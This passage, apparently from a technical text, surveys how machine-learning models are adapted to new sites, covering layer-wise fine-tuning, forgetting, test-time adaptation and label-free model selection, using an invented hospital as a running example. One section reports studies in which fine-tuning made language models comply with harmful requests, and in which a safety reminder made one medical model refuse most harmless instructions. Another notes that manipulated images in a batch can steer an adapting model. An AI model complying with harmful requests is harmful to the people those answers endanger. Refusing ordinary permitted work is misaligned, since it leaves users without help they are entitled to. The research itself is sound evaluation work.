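2. Full fine-tuning changes v and the feature together. The labelled examples provide no reason to change the coefficient of x₂, so it stays at 1 while the coefficient of x₁ grows. If the training steps are very small, training ends with v at 1.25 and the feature at 1.6x₁ + x₂. The model calculates 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits every labelled example but is wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.
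3. If engineers train the last layer first and then fine-tune everything, v is already 2 when the second stage begins. There is no error left to correct, so the feature stays as it was.

The two-stage method also worked on real networks, which are more complicated. On average, it was 1% more accurate than full fine-tuning on the labelled distribution and 10% more accurate on the other distribution. Stopping full fine-tuning early did not solve the problem.

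However, Kumar and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning could do better than last-layer training on the other distribution when the pretrained features were poor or the two distributions were very similar. Their networks also had to learn a new last layer from scratch, whereas a pneumonia classifier already has one that works at another hospital. It may therefore need smaller changes, which would distort its features less.

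### Choosing layers to suit the shift

The last layer is sometimes the wrong one to retrain. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, retrained one block of layers at a time and froze the rest. Retraining the first block worked best when the target images had noise, blur or similar corruption, and on one collection of small photographs it beat full fine-tuning by almost 3% on average. A middle block worked best when each class contained new kinds of object, and the last layer worked best when the link between features and labels had changed.

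Their explanation is that each kind of shift leaves most of what the network has learned intact. A change of camera affects local details such as contrast, which the early layers process, while a change in labelling affects only the final step. For the invented hospital, this reasoning favours fine-tuning the early layers if the scanner caused the shift, and the last layer if the radiologists label by a different standard.

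Lee and colleagues also tested on two of the WILDS datasets. Their network came from CLIP, so the accuracies below are not comparable with the earlier WILDS results.

| Layers retrained | Tumour slides from a new hospital | Land use from satellites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer, which processes the raw image | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three | 92.5% | 39.8% |
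| Last three | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Tumour slides from different hospitals differ mainly in colour and lighting, and retraining only the embedding layer worked best for them. Retraining the last three layers gained only 1.3 points on the slides, but it worked best for satellite images, in which the shape and spacing of buildings vary between regions.

This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because Lee and colleagues found the best block by trying all of them. They also tested automatic ways of choosing layers, which did not beat choosing by hand. On the corrupted photographs, tuning only the first block worked well even with one labelled image per class, and its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as labels were added. The method is therefore most attractive to a hospital that has few labels but knows what has changed.

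Engineers working with large models often use low-rank adapters instead. They freeze a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns and replace it in the calculation with

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 768 and r = 8, training has to learn 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%. Removing BA restores the original model exactly, but how much of the old evidence applies while BA is in place is a question for the safety case.

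Fine-tuning can still go wrong when it trains only a small number of parameters. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports on 264 language models fine-tuned with adapters and similar methods. Ten failed to produce valid probabilities, mostly after training with a high learning rate (the size of each training step) or with particular combinations of method and data. The researchers excluded another 19 because their usefulness had changed drastically, with losses of up to 85%.

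*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extending a language model's pre-training can make it perform worse after fine-tuning, both on the new task and on general text. A lower learning rate sometimes reduced or delayed the damage.

### Forgetting the source

Catastrophic forgetting is a model's loss of old abilities as it learns from new data. *Uncertainty-aware Test-Time Training (UT3) for Efficient On-the-fly Domain Adaptive Dense Regression* (Upadhyay, 2025) measured it in Monodepth2, a network that estimates the distance to everything in a camera image. Upadhyay started with a network trained on KITTI, a collection of real daytime driving scenes, and fine-tuned separate copies on simulated scenes with darkness, fog or rain. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the true distance, so 0.115 means estimates were off by 11.5% on average.

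| Training | Error on KITTI | Night | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI only | 0.115 | 0.322 | 0.301 | 0.281 |
| Then night scenes | 0.462 | 0.263 | 0.288 | 0.272 |
| Then fog scenes | 0.397 | 0.299 | 0.203 | 0.268 |
| Then rain scenes | 0.411 | 0.312 | 0.294 | 0.197 |

Fine-tuning on night scenes reduced the error on those scenes by 18% but quadrupled it on KITTI. With these error rates in a real car, the fine-tuned model would have a lower average error than the original only if night scenes made up more than 85% of the car's driving.

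Darkness is probably not the only reason the night version got worse on KITTI. It also improved slightly on fog and rain images from the same simulator, so part of the decline may come from the move from real images to simulated ones. Monodepth2 learns from video instead of measured distances, so the experiment shows forgetting in general, not the effect of fine-tuning on labels.

Fine-tuning on local films could weaken a model's ability to recognise rare conditions that appear in the source data but not in the local sample. This matters even if the hospital uses the model only on its own patients, because some of them may have those conditions. If a condition affects one patient in 500, a random sample of 300 films will more often than not contain no example of it. A test on local films that also lack the condition would not reveal the loss.

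One remedy is replay, which mixes stored source cases into the training data. The most complete version retrains the model on all the old and new data together. Both versions require access to the source data, and stored cases take up memory on a device such as a car's computer.

Mixed training can also teach the network to use the patient's hospital to predict illness, as Zech and colleagues found, unless both hospitals have the same proportion of ill patients in the training data. In the NHS comparison, Yang and colleagues found that their multi-site model had a lower AUC than unchanged imported models at three trusts and a similar one at the fourth.

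Regularisation works without source data by penalising changes to the original weights. The penalty of Li and colleagues in the previous section treats all weights alike. Elastic weight consolidation gives more protection to those that matter most for the source task:

loss = target loss + β Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θₛ,ⱼ)².

Here θₛ,ⱼ is the original value of weight j, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fⱼ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how quickly the source loss would rise if the weight changed. With β = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss if Fⱼ is 10, but only 0.001 if Fⱼ is 0.1. The developer can calculate Fⱼ once from the source data and supply it with the model, so no patient's film has to leave the first hospital.

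Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022) used this penalty in *DIRA* to adapt image classifiers with only 2 to 100 labelled target images. The formula is an approximation that holds only near the original weights, so they started every new adaptation from a saved copy of the original model. They report less forgetting and large gains in accuracy on standard collections of corrupted images. They also note that a system may need a new safety assessment after it adapts.

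The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to keep both the original and the fine-tuned model and use each where it works best. This is easy when the models serve two different hospitals, but harder in a car at dusk, which needs a rule for when to switch. That rule can fail, and engineers have to test and maintain two models. Adapters reduce the storage needed, because both versions share the frozen weights.

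### Language models adapted to medicine or law

Companies often fine-tune general language models on medical or legal text. The models' developers have usually trained them to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can weaken that behaviour and other things the models have learned. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning even on harmless data could make chat models from OpenAI and Meta less likely to refuse such requests.

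Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how consistent this effect is. They fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, repeated each run with five random seeds, and gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning substantially increased compliance in every case, but the amount varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Comparing a model before and after a single fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence about a difference of a few percentage points.

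Several studies from 2026 found similar losses, including in models adapted to medicine:

- In *RefusalGuard* (2026), models fine-tuned with ordinary low-rank adapters on a harmless general collection refused only 61% to 66% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on medical exam questions also substantially weakened refusals.
- *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the general ones they came from. Safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one.
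- In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of the Qwen3-8B model did worse than the original on every safety measure. When the researchers changed only a patient's demographic details, its judgments were biased in 13 of 40 pairs of cases, compared with 6 of 40 for the original. With so few pairs, chance could explain that particular difference (p is about 0.11 on Fisher's exact test).

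Other tests found little change on average. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, to language models controlling a simulated hospital robot. Seven of the 14 medical models violated medical ethics less often than their general counterparts. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

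Medical fine-tuning made some models safer and others less safe, and these effects partly cancelled out, so this result does not show that fine-tuning leaves each model's safety unchanged. Many of the pairs also belonged to the Llama family, whose models had an average violation rate of 81%, and a model that already follows most harmful instructions cannot become much less safe.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found the same pattern within individual models. Six medical and general models had average risk scores between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5. But a developer who looked only at these averages would miss that two of the medical versions mentioned high-risk medicines less often than their general counterparts, and that overconfidence was more severe after some medical fine-tuning.

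Averages are also a poor target for training. If a developer allows the average rate of harmful answers to rise by one percentage point, a model could answer every dangerous question about overdoses and still meet that limit, if those questions made up less than 1% of the test. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the share of test cases on which the model gets worse by more than a set amount. This still permits some serious failures, so a developer may need separate limits for the most dangerous topics.

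Researchers can partly explain the damage. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the weight changes that improve a new task often conflict with those that preserve safety. The training data also matters. A model that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned on its own answers was much less harmful than one fine-tuned on people's answers to the same questions, so the training procedure alone caused little of the damage. A medical developer cannot simply train a model on its own answers, because the model has to learn something new.

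Defences that act during fine-tuning have done well in their developers' own tests. The method in *RefusalGuard* kept refusal rates around 95% on the general and medical data, though task performance fell slightly. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes a form of regularisation that adapts during training. This method kept the success rate of harmful requests low across a wide range of learning rates, even when the training data were harmful.

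Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning it. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, used the original model to restore refusals in published medical, legal and financial models. The repaired models refused substantially more harmful requests, kept their specialist knowledge, and refused hardly any more harmless requests than before.

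Reminding the model in its prompt to behave responsibly was much less effective. Nakao and Takemoto tried this on 17 of the least safe models, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one small medical model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. Developers who try any of these defences need to test the fine-tuned model on both harmful and harmless requests, preferably over several training runs. They also need to check whether fine-tuning has changed their legal duties under the rules for modified general-purpose models.

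### Changing the site instead of the model

Making the target data look like the source data is sometimes easier than retraining the model. A hospital could adjust a new scanner's image processing to match the old one's contrast, or correct films stored with black and white reversed. The model's weights stay the same, but the hospital still has to test the whole system on its own films.

*Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Amazon to detect bent or misplaced prongs on the forks that carry goods between floors in automated lifts. The team trained three models in a laboratory, then tried them in a working warehouse, Facility B, without labelling images there for retraining.

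Most of the work went into setting up the camera. In the laboratory, the researchers chose a front view that showed one fork at a time against a plain wall. At Facility B, one lift's lowest fork position was a metre above the floor, so they moved the camera to get as similar a view as they could. The new view showed two forks, and the researchers had to write extra software to separate them. They also set the camera to take a picture only when a fork passed through a chosen area, so that the fork would appear in roughly the same place as in the training images.

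| Model | Score for detecting fork parts in the laboratory | Accuracy at Facility B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.4% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.2% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.4% |

The laboratory scores hardly predicted these differences. Liu and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's success to its transformer architecture, but it was the only transformer among the three models, which also differed in other ways. A matched camera view was not enough, and only images from the new site showed which model would work there.

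Even the 93.4% doesn't measure how many damaged forks the system would catch. For each model, the accuracy and the false-positive rate add up to 100%, which suggests that all 1,089 test images showed undamaged forks and, if so, that a system that never raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

Liu and colleagues propose reporting a fork only after two alarms, and calculate that this could eliminate false alarms. But the 20 forks in the test averaged about four alarms each over 54 pictures. If the two alarms could come at any time, the rule would flag most undamaged forks, so the two alarms would at least have to come within a short time of each other.

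At Facility A, the approach failed before any model could be tested. Wires blocked the floor position, a wide-angle camera could not capture all the prongs, and obstacles near the top of the lift prevented a proper front view. Liu and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 100,000 training images to handle the varied backgrounds there.

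## Adapting while in use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, unlike fine-tuning and alignment, which change it beforehand. The model learns from the unlabelled cases it has to judge. This suits conditions that change faster than people can label data, such as fog thickening around a car's camera. The drawback is that the version of the model giving an answer may never have been tested.

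### From new statistics to new weights

The simplest version needs no training. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature z:

output = g(z − μ)/σ + b.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the source data, and g and b are numbers learned in training. The adaptation replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of target cases. Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the source data, and a new scanner adds 3 to every value. With the old statistics, an average film gets (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5 before g and b are applied, so later layers treat it as unusual. With the batch's own mean of 8, it gets 0, as it would have at the source.

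The calculation is the same if the mean has risen because more patients are ill. In that case, the new statistics remove some of the evidence of illness.

TENT, published in 2021, also changes g and b. Its loss is the entropy of the model's own predictions,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Lower entropy means a more confident prediction. TENT works through the incoming data as follows:

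1. Normalise the batch with its own statistics and give the predictions.
2. Calculate their average entropy.
3. Change g and b in every normalisation layer by a small step that lowers the entropy, leaving all other weights alone.
4. Use the new g and b for the next batch.

This can help because confident predictions are usually right more often than doubtful ones. But the loss is computed without the right answer. A film with a pneumonia score of 0.60 has an entropy of 0.67, and raising the score to 0.99 cuts the entropy to 0.06 whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The sharpened scores may also no longer be accurate probabilities, which the output correction for label shift requires.

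Later methods try to limit the damage from wrong predictions. EATA (2022) skips images with high entropy and images whose predictions resemble those it has already learned from. It also uses the penalty from elastic weight consolidation to limit forgetting. SAR (2023) skips high-entropy images too, and looks for weights that keep entropy low even when changed slightly. If average entropy falls suspiciously low, SAR restores the source weights.

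CoTTA (2022) is a form of self-training. Its teacher and student both start as copies of the source model, and the teacher then follows the student slowly:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student.

After about 700 steps, the starting weights still contribute half of each teacher weight, so a few bad batches have little effect on the teacher. CoTTA also resets about 1% of the student's weights, chosen at random, to their source values at each step.

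Under favourable conditions, adaptation greatly improves accuracy. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, tested several methods on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The methods received 64 images of mixed classes at a time, restarted from the unadapted network for each corruption, and had unlimited time. The unadapted network classified 18.2% of images correctly. Recomputing the statistics raised this to 31.7%, TENT to 42.9%, SAR to 44.1%, and EATA without its penalty to 48.4%.

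### Resetting or carrying on

Episodic adaptation resets the model to its source weights at set points, which may be after every case or only when conditions change. Continual adaptation carries what the model has learned from each case into the next, so the model can accumulate mistakes as well as knowledge of the new environment.

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, compared the two using ImageNet-C images that arrived one at a time. In some tests they restored the source weights before each corruption, and in others they let the model run through all 15 corruptions without a scheduled reset. They also varied the image order, either mixing the classes or showing all the images of one class before the next. The table gives average accuracy, including that of their own method, OriTTA.

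| Method | Restored, mixed classes | Restored, one class at a time | Not restored, mixed classes | Not restored, one class at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 24.1% | 24.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 30.8% | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 49.0% | 40.8% | about 42% |

Every method did worse without resets. EATA's accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the images. With another type of network, a vision transformer, and no resets, it was 59.9% when the classes were mixed and 9.1% when the same images arrived class by class.

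Hospital cases don't arrive in random order either. A screening session may produce hours of films from healthy people. The batch statistics then describe healthy people on the new scanner, so the first ill patient's film may be normalised misleadingly. A batch of one gives even less information. Hwang and colleagues tested six earlier methods on a network with batch normalisation, using CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted photographs in 100 classes. Three of the six scored below 11% with single images, even with resets and mixed classes.

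### Collapse onto a few classes

Minimising entropy can drive a network to give every film the same diagnosis, because predicting "pneumonia" with complete certainty each time gives an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. As a model collapses towards this solution, its predictions concentrate on a few classes, its confidence rises and its loss falls. An engineer who watched only the loss would mistake the collapse for successful adaptation.

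Collapse can also depend on chance. Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test 100 times, starting each run from the source weights with the images in a new random order. They counted a run as collapsed if accuracy fell below 5%. TENT collapsed in every run, while three newer methods, DeYO, SaTeen and ReCAP, collapsed in 66%, 62% and 33% of runs. ReCAP's average accuracy of 39.2% therefore combines two very different outcomes, and a developer who ran it once could easily have seen only the good one.

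EATA, SAR and OriTTA never collapsed in this test, but with 100 runs the true collapse rate could still be as high as about 3%. Surviving one corruption from a fresh start is also weak evidence of how a method will perform in longer use, as SAR's average of 12.7% over the full sequence shows.

OriTTA leaves the network's last layer unchanged and uses it to calculate, before any test data arrive, where the features of each class should lie. It then learns, without minimising entropy, only from images whose features are already near the calculated position for their predicted class. This assumes that the corruption has moved the images' features without changing their correct classes.

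OriTTA also has a collapse detector that doesn't depend on the order of the incoming images. It stores one image for each class and regularly reclassifies them all. If more than 25% get the same answer, it restores the source weights. This threshold would not work for a classifier with two classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A healthy model would give each answer to one of the two stored images, which is 50%, so every check would trigger a reset. A hospital would need to store many images of each class and choose another threshold.

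### When the source model has failed too

Many continual methods pull the adapting weights back towards the source model. This helps only if the source model still works. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes tests on a stream of photographs with gradually changing corruption. At the hardest level, the source model's accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 76% on clean photographs, but existing methods kept pulling towards it just as strongly.

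The researchers' method, RMemSafe, multiplies the pull by

1 − H/log K,

where H is the entropy of the source model's predictions and K is the number of classes. At the hardest level this factor was about 0.26, so the pull was 3.8 times weaker. Across three levels of difficulty, RMemSafe's average error was 1.05 percentage points lower than that of the strongest earlier method. But the researchers' own breakdown credits only about 0.04 points of this to the weaker pull and its related terms. Most of the rest came from averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image.

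They also deliberately damaged a source model, reducing its accuracy on clean images from 75% to 12%. RMemSafe's advantage grew from 0.23 to 1.17 points as the source model got worse. But the factor fell only from about 0.84 to 0.78, so the other parts of the method may explain much of the growing advantage.

A confidently wrong source model makes low-entropy predictions, so RMemSafe treats it as reliable. The researchers confirmed that the method lost its advantage with such a source. This is a serious limitation for the invented hospital, whose new scanner may be causing confident false alarms.

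Resets can have the same problem. At the hardest level, a vision transformer reached 24.0% accuracy with the continual method ROID. Adding resets triggered by signs of collapse reduced this to 16.0%, not far above the source model's 13.4%. But the same resets raised a different network's accuracy by 1.5 points, even though that network's source model was worse. The researchers could not explain the difference.

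### Delay

Updating weights takes time, and a camera keeps producing images during the update. Sreeram and colleagues measured the effect by sending a new batch of 64 images every 39.9 milliseconds, about as fast as the unadapted network could process them. A method missed any batches that arrived while it was still busy. The last column counts every image in a missed batch as wrong.

| Method | Time per batch | Batches answered | Accuracy on those batches | Accuracy on all images |
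|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Recomputed statistics | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| TENT | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| EATA without its penalty | 97.7 ms | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

Under time limits, TENT and SAR did worse than no adaptation. TENT produced its predictions in 41.1 milliseconds but took another 56 to update the weights, and the system could not start on the next batch until the update finished. When batches arrived a quarter as often, the methods ranked almost the same as they did without time limits. These timings come from one graphics card, and the ranking changes with the hardware. Such delays don't matter in a hospital that takes a few X-rays a minute, but they may matter in a car.

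Another test limited the total extra computing time to one second per corruption, after which the weights stayed fixed. TENT classified 32.1% of images correctly while adapting and 0.1% afterwards, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. SAR and EATA without its penalty also fell to 0.1%. Sreeram and colleagues blame normalisation statistics gathered from too few batches. One method that kept the source statistics held its accuracy at 32.2%. Stopping the updates therefore does not restore the original model.

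### Harm to individual cases

Adaptation can make many individual results worse even when it leaves the average unchanged. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that outline organs in scans or objects in road scenes. The main test used 230 heart MRI cases from a different scanner vendor than the source data's. For each case, the researchers started with the source weights, made four updates with a method similar to EATA, recorded the result and reset the model.

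They measured accuracy by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true outlines divided by their combined size, so a perfect outline scores 1. Adaptation changed the score by an average of +0.00006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0012 to +0.0014. But 58.7% of cases got worse, by an average of 0.005, and the other 41.3% improved by an average of 0.007. Most of these changes are small compared with the average score of 0.849, so the 58.7% is not an estimate of the share of patients who would have been harmed.

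A small change in Dice can still hide a serious local error. In one image slice, adaptation raised the score from 0.55 to 0.56 while drawing a large right ventricle where there was none. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, harmful accepted area:

1. Find every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) where the adapted outline differs from the source model's.
2. Group the voxels that touch into regions, and ignore regions smaller than 16 voxels.
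3. Call a region harmful if the adapted model makes more errors in it than the source model did.
4. Divide the number of voxels in harmful regions by the number of all changed voxels.

Suppose adaptation changes 1,000 voxels, of which 600 are in a region that improves, 300 in a region that gets worse and 100 in tiny specks. The harmful accepted area is 300/1,000 = 0.30. If adaptation changes nothing, the value is defined as zero. A low value can mean that a method makes good changes, hardly any changes, or changes too small to be counted, so Wang and colleagues report the Dice score beside it.

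The remedy is a rule for deciding, after one update, whether to continue. For the heart scans, the method measures the share of voxels on which the source and adapted outlines disagree. If this share is high compared with 20 earlier cases, the method returns the source model's outline without adapting it. If the share is low, the method makes three updates. If it is in between, the method makes two updates and then moves the weights halfway back to the source model's values.

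With the rule, the system skipped adaptation for 130 of the 230 heart cases, and the share that got worse fell to 20.0%. The average Dice score was still the same as without adaptation. The table compares this with the results for prostate scans and for road scenes at night, where the details of the rule differed. The fourth column gives a rough estimate of the result if the system skipped the same number of cases at random and adapted to the rest in the usual way.

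| Images | Mean change in overlap, always adapting | Worse, always adapting | Worse, declining at random | Worse, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI | +0.00006 | 58.7% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Prostate MRI | +0.009 | 48.4% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Roads at night | −0.012 | 57.5% | 34.2% | 25.5% |

Most of the fall from 58.7% to 20.0% thus comes from adapting fewer cases. On the heart scans, the rule's choice of which cases to decline explains more of the improvement in harmful accepted area. That area was 0.177 with four updates every time, 0.061 when the study declined the same number of cases as the rule but at random, and 0.013 with the rule. However, only 17 of the 230 cases still had a changed region large enough to count.

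Never adapting would have given the same average Dice score on the heart scans without making any cases worse. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that nobody could have known it beforehand. On road scenes in fog, rain and snow, however, adapting with the rule improved the average slightly.

The study has several other limits:

- The researchers could see the heart test data when they designed the rule, so its results there are probably too good. Compared with the best fixed number of updates, it reduced harmful accepted area by 90% on the heart scans but by only 39% on a separate prostate collection that played no part in the design. On that collection, it chose cases no better than chance.
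- On the main prostate test, the rule gave up accuracy. Its average Dice score was 0.013 lower than that of a single update for every case, and more of the cases it adapted got worse than better.
- None of the signals that the study tested could predict which cases would have a lower Dice score. They predicted only harmful accepted area.
- The cut-offs for the heart scans come from just 20 cases. Resampling those cases changed the rule's decision for a median of 15.2% of the test cases.
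- Setting up the rule requires some labelled cases from the new site, and nobody has tested it in clinical use.

The cut-offs also need to be reset for each kind of image. When the researchers applied a similar rule to retinal photographs without resetting the cut-offs, it rejected 97.8% of cases and eliminated the small benefit of adaptation.

### Influence through incoming data

Anyone who supplies data to a model that learns from incoming data has some influence over its weights. If the model adapts continually, that influence can last after the data are gone. If the model uses batch statistics, each case's result also depends partly on the other cases in its batch, so one sender's images could change the result for someone else's.

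In 2023, Tong Wu and colleagues showed that a few manipulated images in a batch could change a model's predictions for the other images. In their tests, starting from a network trained to resist manipulated images reduced the problem. Relying more on source statistics when normalising also reduced it, but gives up some of the benefit of adapting. In 2024, Park and colleagues tested using the median of a batch instead of its mean, because a few extreme values affect a median less.

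Entropy filters and collapse detectors offer only partial protection, because their designers built them to handle accidental errors. Processing each case alone and resetting the model afterwards is safer, because one patient's film can't affect another's result. A hospital can also restrict adaptation to images from its own machines.

### What the evidence has to cover

Test results for the source weights don't show how well a model performs once it changes in use. Testing is still fairly simple if the system resets after every case, processes cases one at a time and makes no random choices. It then always gives the same answer for the same film, so engineers can treat the source weights and the update rule as one fixed system and measure its errors on labelled films. They should measure the average change and also count the cases that adaptation made worse.

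Continual adaptation is much harder to test because the model's output for a film depends on the films it processed before. Engineers have to replay many sequences of labelled films, each at least as long as the model will run between resets. The sequences should include long runs of one class and sudden changes of equipment. Engineers also have to test on the hardware the site will use.

The evidence has to specify which weights can change, how large each step is, how many steps are allowed and which cases the system may learn from. Limiting how many weights can change doesn't by itself limit the harm. Wang and colleagues changed only 0.19% of the weights in the road-scene network, yet its results got worse on most of the night images. A more direct limit is to run the approved model alongside the adapting one on every case, and send the case to a person if their answers differ. This would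 miss cases where both models make the same mistake.

The site also needs a tested way to return to the approved model. It must keep a protected copy of the weights and normalisation statistics, since the experiment with frozen weights shows that stopping the updates is not enough. It needs to know what triggers the return, how long it takes and who can order it. If the approved model fails in the new conditions, as the source models did under heavy corruption, people have to take over the task. Investigators will also need a record of which weights produced each answer. Alarms can help detect problems during use, and regulators may restrict models that keep learning, but neither replaces this evidence.

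The invented hospital has little reason to adapt its model while the model is in use. Its scanner is new but doesn't change from one film to the next, and its radiologists can label a sample within days. The hospital can therefore do any adaptation before use and have only one fixed model to test.

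## Choosing and testing the adapted model

Before a hospital tests an adapted model, it must choose one from many candidates. Every adaptation method has settings, such as β, the weight of alignment in the training loss. Engineers also save checkpoints, or versions of the network, throughout each training run because the last one is not always the best. Nine methods with three settings each and 50 checkpoints per run give 9 × 3 × 50 = 1,350 candidates.

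Engineers normally compare the candidate models on labelled cases from the place where the model will work, but in unsupervised domain adaptation they have none. Published results often depend on target labels anyway. Huang and colleagues point out that, for every method they compared with their own on one benchmark, the reported figure was the best target accuracy, which nobody can find without target labels. A hospital without target labels has to rank the candidates by a label-free score, which is computed from source data and unlabelled target data.

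### Label-free scores

The simplest score is accuracy on held-out source films. This score does not measure performance on the target, and adaptation can raise it while making the model less accurate there. In the digit experiments of Zhao and colleagues, accuracy on the source kept improving while accuracy on the target fell.

Importance-weighted validation scores a model by the average of wL over held-out source films, where w is a film's importance weight and L is the model's loss on it. This is the weighted source error from the discussion of covariate shift. When the inputs are whole images, a few films get most of the weight, so the score can vary greatly from one sample of films to the next.

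You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried to reduce this instability. Their method, deep embedded validation (DEV), has two additions. It computes the weights from each candidate's own features instead of the images, because adaptation has already made the features of the two domains more alike. It also corrects for chance variation in the weights, whose true average is 1:

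DEV = average(wL) + η · (average(w) − 1), with η = −Cov(wL, w)/Var(w).

Suppose the weighted error is 0.22, the weights in this sample average 1.10, and η is −0.2. The average weight is 0.10 above its expected value of 1, so DEV lowers the estimate to 0.22 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.20.

Kaichao You and colleagues tuned one adaptation method on VisDA and another on Office-31, a collection of pictures of office objects. The table gives the accuracy on the target domain of the model they selected with each score.

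| Chosen by | VisDA | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Importance-weighted validation | 54.7% | 83.7% |
| DEV | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| Target labels | 72.6% | 88.2% |

DEV did almost as well as target labels here, but it can fail completely when alignment matches the wrong classes. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the aligned features have the same distribution in both domains, so every weight is 1 and DEV equals the source error, which is zero even though the target error is 100%.

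Prediction entropy favours candidates that are confident about target films, even if they give every film the same diagnosis. A variant called InfoMax also rewards candidates for using all the classes. This rules out models that give only one diagnosis, but it favours models that flag about half of the patients, whatever the true rate of illness.

Circular validation adapts the model twice:

1. Adapt from source to target, and predict labels for the target films.
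2. Treat those predictions as true labels, and adapt back from target to source.
3. Compare the resulting predictions for the source films with their real labels.

If the first adaptation lost the information needed for diagnosis, the last step should expose the loss, but two mistakes can cancel out. In the same counterexample, the first adaptation swaps the two classes and the second swaps them back, so circular validation gives a perfect score to a model that is wrong about every target case. Circular validation also doubles the training, which takes a lot of computation for large networks.

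### How well the scores choose

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tested 20 shallow adaptation methods, which adjust fixed features instead of training a deep network, on 51 shifts from eight real collections of images, text, tables and brain signals. They chose each method's settings with label-free scores. Two simple linear alignments had the best average ranks: CORAL, which matches correlations, and a linear form of optimal transport.

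| Collection | Source-only model | CORAL | Linear optimal transport | Model trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 65% | 65% | 66% | 89% |
| Office-Home | 56% | 57% | 57% | 80% |
| Handwritten digits | 54% | 62% | 64% | 96% |
| Newsgroup messages | 59% | 73% | 82% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 70% | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Mushrooms | 72% | 72% | 76% | 100% |
| Phishing websites | 91% | 92% | 91% | 97% |
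| Brain signals | 55% | 62% | 61% | 64% |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 10.66 | 5.08 | 4.06 | 1.55 |

These two methods gained little on half the collections, but they never did noticeably worse than the source-only model. More flexible methods sometimes gained more and sometimes lost a lot. The results still slightly overstate performance, because Lalou and colleagues used average target accuracy to choose the score for each method.

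In the same study, the correlation between score and true target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for importance weighting and 0.34 for a score called MixVal. It was at most 0.06 for DEV, entropy and another score based on the model's predictions. Even when circular validation or importance weighting gave a score near 1, true accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. Choosing settings with a label-free score instead of target labels lowered some methods' accuracy by up to 10%.

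The correlation of 0.71 probably overstates how useful circular validation would be to a hospital. It pools results from all the collections, and some collections are easier than others for every candidate. A hospital has only one set of films and needs to rank the candidates correctly on that set.

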